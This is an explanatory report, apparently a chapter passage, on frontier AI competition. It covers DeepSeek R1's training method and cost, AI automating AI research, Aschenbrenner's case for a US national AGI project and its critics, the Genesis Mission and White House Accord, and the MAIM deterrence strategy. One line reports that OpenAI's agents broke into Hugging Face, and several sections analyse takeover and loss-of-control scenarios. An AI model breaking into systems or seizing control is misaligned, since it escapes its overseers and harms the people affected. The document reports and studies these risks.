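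DeepSeek published the method as well as the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes starting from V3, a general model the company had finished a month earlier, and training it on questions with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program marked them. Training made answers that scored above the group average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 were right, with a reward of 1 each, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer would get a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6. Without being shown how to reason, the model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the mathematics competition over 10,400 rounds, and it began to write longer answers in which it checked its own work. This first version's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce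 R1.

The argument about cost started with V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave the training time as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Many people doubted so low a figure. Epoch AI estimated how much computation a model of that design and amount of training data should need, and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported. It guessed that the reasoning stage, which produced R1, had cost another $1 million. DeepSeek gave a lower figure of $294,000 when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, as reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. That matches the reported 147,000 or so chip-hours at $2 each.

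The better objection is that these figures cover only the final training runs. DeepSeek said the V3 figure left out earlier research and experiments, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned against treating $5 million as the cost of a leading model. By one estimate, final runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent closer to $60 million on computing, not counting salaries. That is still much less than the American companies were spending.

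A company that wants to do what DeepSeek did from scratch would pay the larger of the two figures. A company that already has a good general model and a copy of the R1 paper would pay something closer to the smaller one, which is why a published method spreads so fast. American critics, including a White House adviser, claimed that DeepSeek had deliberately distilled OpenAI's models. If so, R1 depended partly on access that OpenAI could restrict in future, although the reasoning stage of training needed only questions and a way to check the answers.

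R1 had caught up with the best publicly available reasoning model, but not with OpenAI's best, o3. OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it in April 2025.

### What the public record leaves out

The tenure figures and the lags are all based on released models, or at least models with enough published test results. If companies wait longer to release their best models, the public record will understate how far ahead they are.

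AI developers restricted access to their models more in 2026 than before. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) estimated that an early version, tested in March, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which was beyond what METR's tasks could measure reliably. At the start of May, the best generally available Claude model was Opus 4.7, which scored 156.3 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 161.0.

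OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group of organizations. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cyber risk, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved a planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

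Developers made most of these decisions for safety reasons, but the decisions also affect competition. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, and rivals have less to imitate. The developer can meanwhile use the model for its own research, which the licensing rules proposed in 2023 would have allowed. However, the known delays have been short. o3 took about four months to go from announcement to release, and Anthropic had a much stronger public model within three months of METR's test of Mythos Preview. A leader would need to hold back a model for longer, or gain much more from it in the meantime, to turn secrecy into a large lead.

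Computing power is also more concentrated than the number of competing models suggests. According to an April 2026 data insight in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google controls the most AI computing power, mainly because it designs its own chips. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and Epoch AI expects the gap with Chinese companies to stay the same or widen over the next two or three years. This imbalance would matter more if AI did the research, because a company with ten times the computing power could run far more automated researchers, and better ones.

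### AI doing AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of how much of their research AI now does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Its "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research.

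OpenAI said in "Research acceleration" (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose what to work on. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

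There is less independent evidence, and it is less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues, in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Cunningham and colleagues similarly found that, in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize something but often fail at complicated debugging.

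Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask what it would take for AI progress to speed up without more people or more chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research produces better algorithms. Whether this runs away depends on the product of three quantities:

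- The first is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so they put it at 1.
- The second is how much capability rises with better algorithms. On the Epoch index it is about 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points.
- The last is how much more productive research becomes with each extra point. They estimate about 9% since coding agents came into use.

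The product has to exceed 1, so if the first two factors are 1 and 6.5, each point would have to raise productivity by more than 15%. At 9%, the product is about 0.6. An outside improvement of 1% in algorithms would then lead to a further 0.6%, then about 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4% before the effect died out, as chain reactions did in Fermi's pile before it went critical. The feedback speeds up progress, but progress still needs a steady supply of people and chips to keep going.

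The finding is quite fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They list another estimate, that algorithms across the whole training process improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 9% to about 7%. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort has been growing much faster than it used to, which pushes the threshold back up. The 9% also relies on staff's reports of their own productivity. Survey estimates range from 1.4 times, among technical workers METR asked, to about 4 times, in Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview, though the surveys all show the figure rising.

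Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways a real acceleration could stall. If AI improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model, the rest soon limit progress. Experiments may need more chips than a company has. AI might also become very good at optimizing algorithms, where answers are easy to check, without getting much better at other work in the economy. This last case might matter a good deal for security even if it added little to economic growth.

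Public scores up to the spring of 2026 showed no sign of runaway progress. The top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 16 points a year from then to GPT-5.5 Pro. The method's designers hoped it would reveal any sudden acceleration, but it can do so only once companies release the models or publish their results.

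### A three-month lag at two speeds

According to several measurements in 2026, AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can handle, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead can handle tasks about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as long as its follower can. If the leader manages tasks of 16 hours, the follower manages about nine and a half. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let the leader handle tasks 8 times (2^3) as long, and the follower would manage only two hours. Earlier arguments about takeoff depended on this idea that accelerating growth widens the capability gap that a fixed lead in time produces.

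The three-month lag might shrink, because AI could also speed up copying, but some parts of catching up are hard to shorten. Epoch AI points out that a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leader has to train its models too, so long training runs would make a one-month doubling time difficult for anyone to reach. That pace would probably require most improvements to come from cheaper steps after the main training run.

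Since 2024, well-funded companies have easily matched one another's public models, and smaller ones have followed within about half a year. This record is good evidence that an ordinary technical breakthrough would not give one company a lasting lead. Reasoning models were as big a breakthrough as any in the period, and OpenAI had them to itself for only a few months. The record is much weaker evidence about a company whose AI does most of its research, because no company was in that position, and the first to reach it may not release the model that does the research.

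## Calls for a United States national AGI project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that the United States government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him that April over what it regarded as a leak, though by his account he had only asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his view.

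The idea of a single project predates Aschenbrenner. Altman asked Musk about a Manhattan Project for AI in 2015, and Hogarth and the proponents of MAGIC called for one international laboratory in 2023. Aschenbrenner's version would belong to the United States and its allies, and its main purpose would be to stay ahead of China.

### From trend lines to automated researchers

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of the series, Aschenbrenner extends three trends. The computing power used to train the best models grows about threefold a year. Better training methods add about another threefold a year by getting more out of each calculation. The third trend is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem in steps.

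In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw computing power to train as GPT-2 had four years earlier. He compared the gain in ability to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He expected more computing power and better methods to produce a further combined gain of 100,000 times by the end of 2027, and with it a second jump in ability of the same size, to models that could do the work of an AI researcher. Together, the trends in computing power and methods amount to a gain of about tenfold a year, or 10,000 times in four years. The remaining factor of ten would have to come from companies spending ahead of the trend, on a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he thought plausible.

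The trends in computing power are fairly well measured, but comparing models to students of different ages is a loose analogy. The trends don't show that a further 100,000-fold increase would take a model from high school level to a research job. Aschenbrenner's better evidence is how badly people had underestimated earlier progress. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024, while experts had predicted little improvement. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, still thought that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions needing more scrutiny, including that developers would get around the shortage of new training text. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released three months after the essays appeared, partly solved this problem.

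The second part, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, adds numerical estimates to a version of Bostrom's intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner estimated that by 2027 a company's chips could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and soon afterward run them at many times human speed. When he wrote, a leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers working on better methods. He thought the automated researchers could make a decade of progress in methods in a year or less.

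He concedes that a million times more research effort would not make research a million times faster, because experiments need chips and the number of chips would be the same. His argument needs only a tenfold speed-up, which would follow if each tenfold increase in effort made progress about one and a half times as fast. He also concedes that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which he guessed would delay things by a couple of years. The objection he found most compelling was from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic AI researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies if extra effort matters so much.

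Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that AI's help with AI research was too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Their estimate is for AI that assists researchers, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument is about AI that replaces them.

### What a lead would be worth in war

In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead would be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence produced a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large an advantage.

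Aschenbrenner thinks that a large enough lead in AI would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could disable an enemy's missiles before launch. After a fast enough intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough. This is close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, though Aschenbrenner writes only about military force.

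The Gulf War comparison doesn't fully support his argument. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a country trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to be nearly certain of finding every submarine, since a single surviving one could destroy a dozen cities. Beating the Iraqi army also didn't give the United States control of Iraq. The coalition didn't try to take the country in 1991, and after the United States did so in 2003, it spent years fighting an insurgency.

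The size of the lead matters too. Chinese models trail by seven months on average. If technology advanced at ten times its usual pace, that lead would equal about six years of ordinary progress. For it to equal even 20 years, technology would have to advance at about 34 times its usual pace for the whole seven months.

Aschenbrenner thought the United States could lose its lead. In his view, China could make good enough AI chips, though they would be two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. He expected power to limit the largest clusters, and in the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China lacked the latest methods, but he expected it to steal them.

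### Weak security

A finished model is a file of numbers, so anyone who steals the file gets everything the developer spent years and billions of dollars producing. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says that American companies were protecting these files, and the methods behind them, about as well as a random start-up would. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any of them, but by his account it admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, where only level 4 might stop the most capable states. The Washington Times (2024) reported similar findings from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, whose chief executive had heard of people taking their laptops to work at the nearest Starbucks.

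Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why companies would not fix their security alone. First, strict security slows research, so a company that accepts a 10% slowdown falls behind a rival that doesn't, even though the country would be much better off with slightly slower research that nobody could steal. Second, companies lack state powers, so they can't vet staff as thoroughly as spies are vetted, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets or put soldiers around a data centre. He quotes an expert's estimate that China could probably still steal an AGI's weights after a private crash programme to improve security, and that only something like a government project would cut the chance to below 10%.

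Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, which Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) listed among his main claims. That period ended in June 2026, and no public evidence settles whether he was right. Chinese developers stayed within months of the leaders, but much of what is known about how they did it doesn't involve theft. DeepSeek published its method for R1, and the American accusations against Chinese companies mostly concern distillation, which guards and vetting don't prevent. To stop it, a developer would have to withdraw its best models from sale, and a government could afford to do that more easily than a company that depends on the income.

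### The Project

Aschenbrenner calls the government effort "The Project" and says in *IV. The Project* that he is mainly predicting it. He notes that in March 2020 the United States went from ignoring the coronavirus to shutting down and spending trillions within weeks. The country was also slow to pursue the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expected a similar shock around 2026 or 2027, perhaps when an AI hacked critical systems by itself or the government discovered Chinese spies inside a laboratory.

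He didn't expect literal nationalisation. He thought the government might deal with AI companies as the Defense Department deals with Boeing, or set up a joint venture with them and the cloud providers. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to pay trillions for chips and power. Because Congress and even the vice president had known nothing about the Manhattan Project, he suggested that the Senate confirm the people in charge.

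His first argument for this is that somebody has to command the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, whereas presidents and generals work under laws, courts and customs that have lasted for centuries. His second is that regulation would be too slow. During an intelligence explosion, officials might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety tests, while spies were reporting that China had stolen the model. He admits that a government project might handle this badly but thinks start-ups would handle it worse.

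Other democracies would join, as Britain did in the secret Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb in 1943. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on who else could build superintelligence. The United States would hold a decisive advantage but use it to control only one technology, which is much less than Bostrom's singleton requires.

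Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty made before that point "fanciful". When each side has thousands of nuclear warheads, a side that cheats by building a few hundred more gains little, so an agreement can last. If a few months' lead on AI were decisive, a side that cheated could gain everything, and each would expect the other to try. He also recognises that a race is dangerous, and says in a footnote that states would have a strong incentive to disable their rivals' computing clusters before anyone got too far ahead.

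### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a milder version, an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually, its adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies enjoyed when the Soviet Union collapsed.

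Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want democracies to lead in AI and to combine a threat with an offer. They compare the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. But Amodei doesn't ask companies to merge. Companies such as his own would keep building AI and work closely with democratic governments, so his proposed entente of democracies would be a single winning side with several AI developers.

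*Machines of Loving Grace* says little about how the coalition would keep control of the AI itself, partly because of the essay's subject. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei later described it as the dream of a civilization in which people had already dealt with the risks. But a strategy for getting there has to work while the risks remain, and a coalition that builds quickly to gain a lead has less time to deal with them.

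### The commission's recommendation

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a program modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission said Congress should give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and direct the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to items in the AI ecosystem.

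Multiyear contracts would let a company build a data centre knowing that the government would still be paying for it several years later. Under the rules for military supplies, a supplier must fill orders rated DO before ordinary orders, and orders rated DX before both. The navy's newest ballistic missile submarines are rated DX. If a factory could make ten large transformers in a year, and a DX-rated AI data centre, a DO-rated weapons plant and a city each ordered ten, the data centre would get all of them.

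The commission's proposed Manhattan Project would mainly have funded and supplied private companies that were already building AI, to speed up their work. Unlike Aschenbrenner, the commission didn't propose to merge the companies, move their researchers to a secure site or put the merged organization under a chain of command.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken justified the recommendation at a hearing by saying that if China got to AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The 793-page report contained no evidence for this claim and mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation. The Chinese government's 2017 plan is for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. This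 is an ambitious target for an ordinary industry, and the plan does not mention superintelligence. Critics recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, although it turned out to have four and the United States had dozens.

Critics also found basic mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model". It defined AGI both as matching or exceeding people at all cognitive work and as surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear when the program would have succeeded. These mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, though a defender of the recommendation could reasonably answer that the errors don't affect whether AGI would be powerful.

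The missing evidence about China is a more serious problem for Kuiken's case. Kuiken could answer that the United States should be first whether or not China is racing, but if China isn't, a publicly announced American crash programme may start the race. The Manhattan Project is a cautionary example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. An opponent of a national AI project, writing for Common Dreams, notes that the German threat had largely faded by the time the work was well under way, yet the work continued. In July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking the president to limit the bomb's use against Japan.

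### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues against racing from Aschenbrenner's own premise. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know it, then China has a strong reason to stop the United States from building it first, by war if necessary. Katzke and Futerman add that a race leaves less time to learn how to control the AI, and that a government that won would have enough power over its own citizens to undermine liberal democracy. Doubting that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage weakens the argument about war, but it also removes much of the reason to race.

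"The Manhattan Trap" concludes that the United States and China face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 20 to a country, losing is worth −20, a catastrophe is worth −100, and nothing happens if both hold back. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 30% whether one country races or both do, and that each is equally likely to win if both race. A country that races alone can then expect 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100, or −16, so it does better to hold back. If its rival is racing, holding back is worth −44 and racing is worth −30, so it does better to race. At a 10% risk, racing alone is worth +8, and the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again. In this example, the trust dilemma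 arises when the risk is above about 17%.

The two sides differ partly about how dangerous superintelligence is and partly about cheating. Aschenbrenner would reply that even a country that prefers mutual restraint can't see a rival's secret work, and that the rival gains everything if it cheats. The best answer is to make cheating visible. The treaty MIRI researchers drafted in 2025 relies on tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres. An effort on Aschenbrenner's scale would be hard to hide because its cluster would need as much electricity as a large country. An intelligence explosion that came mostly from better methods on existing chips would be much easier to conceal.

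Those who favour deterrence by mutual sabotage, discussed in the next section, make the related objection that a national project would invite its rivals to attack it.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, criticized Amodei's strategy on different grounds. He thought people were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, the first country to build it gains nothing, because the AI ends up in charge. He called this a suicide race, since everyone loses whichever country gets there first, and proposed that each country restrict AGI for its own protection and keep building more limited AI tools.

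Aschenbrenner answers that a country two years ahead can stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, while a country two months ahead cannot. This is sensible if six months is enough, but Tegmark had no reason to think it would be, and MIRI had already concluded that nobody would solve alignment in time. The measured lead over China also weakens the argument, because it is seven months and a six-month pause would use up almost all of it.

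### One project or several

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought took the race with China as given and compared one Western project with several by their effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging Western companies into one project would stop them from cutting corners to beat one another, but it might alarm China into trying harder. It is also unclear whether merging would lengthen the Western lead. If five companies with equal computing power merged, the project would have five times as much as any one of them, which is nearly a year and a half of growth at Aschenbrenner's rate. It would gain this only once, and it would lose the competitive pressure that had made the companies work so fast.

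Security doesn't clearly favour a merger either. A single project would have fewer people and buildings to protect and more help from the intelligence agencies, but it would be the obvious target, and foreign spies would probably give it their full attention sooner. The government could also impose strict security on several companies without merging them, which weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that the threat of theft is enough to justify the Project.

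The comparison is less balanced on concentration of power. When there are several projects, each can expose or resist another that tries to use AI to seize control, and customers and the state can turn to a competitor, but a single project has no such rivals. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that a merger would be a bad idea, mainly for this reason. They also said a merger was not inevitable, and thought people should work on making either arrangement go well.

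Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection about power. He writes that the American military could already take over the country, and that nobody thinks the solution is for private companies to own nuclear weapons. He relies on institutions to prevent a takeover, including generals who would refuse an illegal order. But elsewhere in the series he warns that a dictator with robot soldiers and police, programmed to obey, would never have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Such robots would also remove the safeguard of an American general who can refuse. His safeguards work because governments need many people's cooperation, and superintelligence would reduce that need in a democracy too.

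### Whether AI resembles a bomb

The phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests a secret government programme with one product. A commentator in Mint pointed out that the American government started and ran the whole effort to build the bomb and controlled nuclear technology afterwards. AI companies started developing AI themselves, and they own the chips, employ the researchers and sell the results to the public. Poneman (2024) concluded in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that governments had already lost the chance to monopolise AI.

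In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of US economic output. The same share would be roughly $120 billion today. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. A government project that matched the Manhattan Project's share would add about a sixth to the four companies' planned spending.

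In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) takes the comparison further than the people who use it, by considering who commands nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can order their use, a rule that makes most Americans uncomfortable and that some members of Congress have tried to change. She sees a similar danger in the heads of AI companies, who decide almost alone whether to release a model that could help criminals harm millions of people. The two cases differ in that nobody has ever released a nuclear weapon to the public for general use, whereas AI does harm after its release, through the people who use it.

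Her point also weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a "sane chain of command". He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in sole charge of the nuclear arsenal, but the existing chain of command already gives the president that power. A national project on that model would move the decision from several executives to one elected official, who might be more accountable but whom nobody could overrule.

Others draw different lessons from the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the original succeeded because of talent and steady research funding, and that China is now the country providing them. A paper from OpenAI on international security suggests that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. If AI is like electricity, using it widely matters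 more than being first, and isolating the best researchers at a secret site could slow its adoption.

Supporters of a national project reply, reasonably, that the Manhattan Project comparison was always about organization rather than physics. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* stresses that scientists made the discoveries in the 1940s while the army built the secret towns, guarded the sites and kept them supplied, and proposes that the army do the same for AI. Aschenbrenner likewise expected civilian uses to return to private companies after the dangerous early period, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. This answers the complaint that AI has too many ordinary uses for a military project, but it doesn't explain how the government would centralize a technology that thousands of people in dozens of companies already understand.

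### What the government did

In February 2025, before the Trump administration had adopted any plan for such a project, its energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge, one of the original project's sites. Congress did not create the program the commission had asked for, but in the defence act for 2026 it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

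On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. It would train scientific models on the data and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and 270 days to show that the platform worked on one of them. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

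The Genesis Mission uses AI to do science, whereas the commission wanted a program to acquire AGI. The companies that joined went on competing with one another and kept their best models, and the order gave them no DX rating. If AI comes to automate research, the companies would build that AI, though the platform might help the government use it.

| Plan | Who builds the most advanced AI | What happens to competing American developers |
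|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | A joint venture under government command | They merge into it |
| The commission's program | Companies with federal contracts and priority supplies | They can go on competing |
| Genesis Mission | Companies, while the government applies AI to science | They go on competing |
| White House Accord | Companies, with outside auditors | They go on competing |

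In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was close to the kind of shock that Aschenbrenner had expected to lead to the Project. The government responded with much lighter measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

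Choosing an intelligence chief for the job fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that the security agencies would get involved. The accord fits that prediction less well because it leaves each company in control of its own AI and has auditors supervise the companies, an approach similar to the 2023 proposals for regulating them.

The administration also began talks with China, which Aschenbrenner had expected to happen only after the United States had clearly won. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". These talks are far from a treaty, but a trust dilemma calls for this kind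 of contact, and a declared race to dominance would make the talks harder to sustain.

Some people wanted the government to go much further that autumn. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called in the news outlet Zeteo for the state to nationalise the AI companies. Nationalising them is a separate choice from racing to build AGI. A government could take over the laboratories to slow them down, or, as the commission proposed, pay private laboratories to move faster. The objection about concentrated power applies to public ownership whether the aim is to speed up or slow down, because one government would control all the most advanced AI in the country.

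The United States has no publicly known national AGI project. As of early October 2026, the government had not merged the leading companies or taken command of their research. A secret programme is possible in principle, but one on the scale Aschenbrenner described would need chips and researchers that the companies visibly still have. He forecast a national project by 2028.

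## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a bid for dominance

Aschenbrenner noted that states would have a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before it got too far ahead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around that incentive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Their paper, "Superintelligence Strategy", argues that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation could keep the peace. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply.

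### Why rivals would not wait

One state's superintelligence could threaten the others in two ways. If the state controls the AI, it may gain enough military power to dominate everybody else. If it loses control, the AI endangers every country, including the state's allies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that other states would treat either prospect as a threat to their survival and would threaten sabotage before the project finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises wouldn't help, since an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

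MAIM is based on Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, seen from the perspective of the states that would lose. Bostrom had already expected powerful states to destroy dangerous projects abroad. The newer claim is that a project might never start if its builders expected such an attack. MAIM resembles the pivotal acts that MIRI discussed, in that one party forcibly stops others from building a dangerous AI, but under MAIM each major state can do this to the others, rather than a company doing it to the whole world.

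Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities that threaten assets other than AI. Escalating in steps gives the state building the AI a chance to back down at each one, and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough. They want states to explain their ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes an early incident for the start of a war. They also want states to put large data centres far from cities, and to learn to tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs a chatbot.

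The comparison with nuclear deterrence implied by the name is misleading in places. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a rival would act before the project was complete. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, listed seven conditions that make MAD stable and found most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, correctly, that two of the seven matter much less here. A state doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike to disrupt a project, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a builder even if the builder never learns who was responsible. The other five conditions still matter: a clear red line, visible violations, a response that reliably works, technology that stays under its owner's control, and a shared understanding of the arrangement.

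Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because sabotage is fairly easy. TIME's essay for a general audience, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more cautious and expects MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, giving his own views, asked why nobody yet saw threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Perhaps no project had come close enough to superintelligence to alarm anyone, or perhaps governments don't think this way. Only the first explanation is compatible with MAIM, so the lack of open threats doesn't show whether MAIM already describes the situation.

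### Nonproliferation, competitiveness and the rejected Manhattan Project

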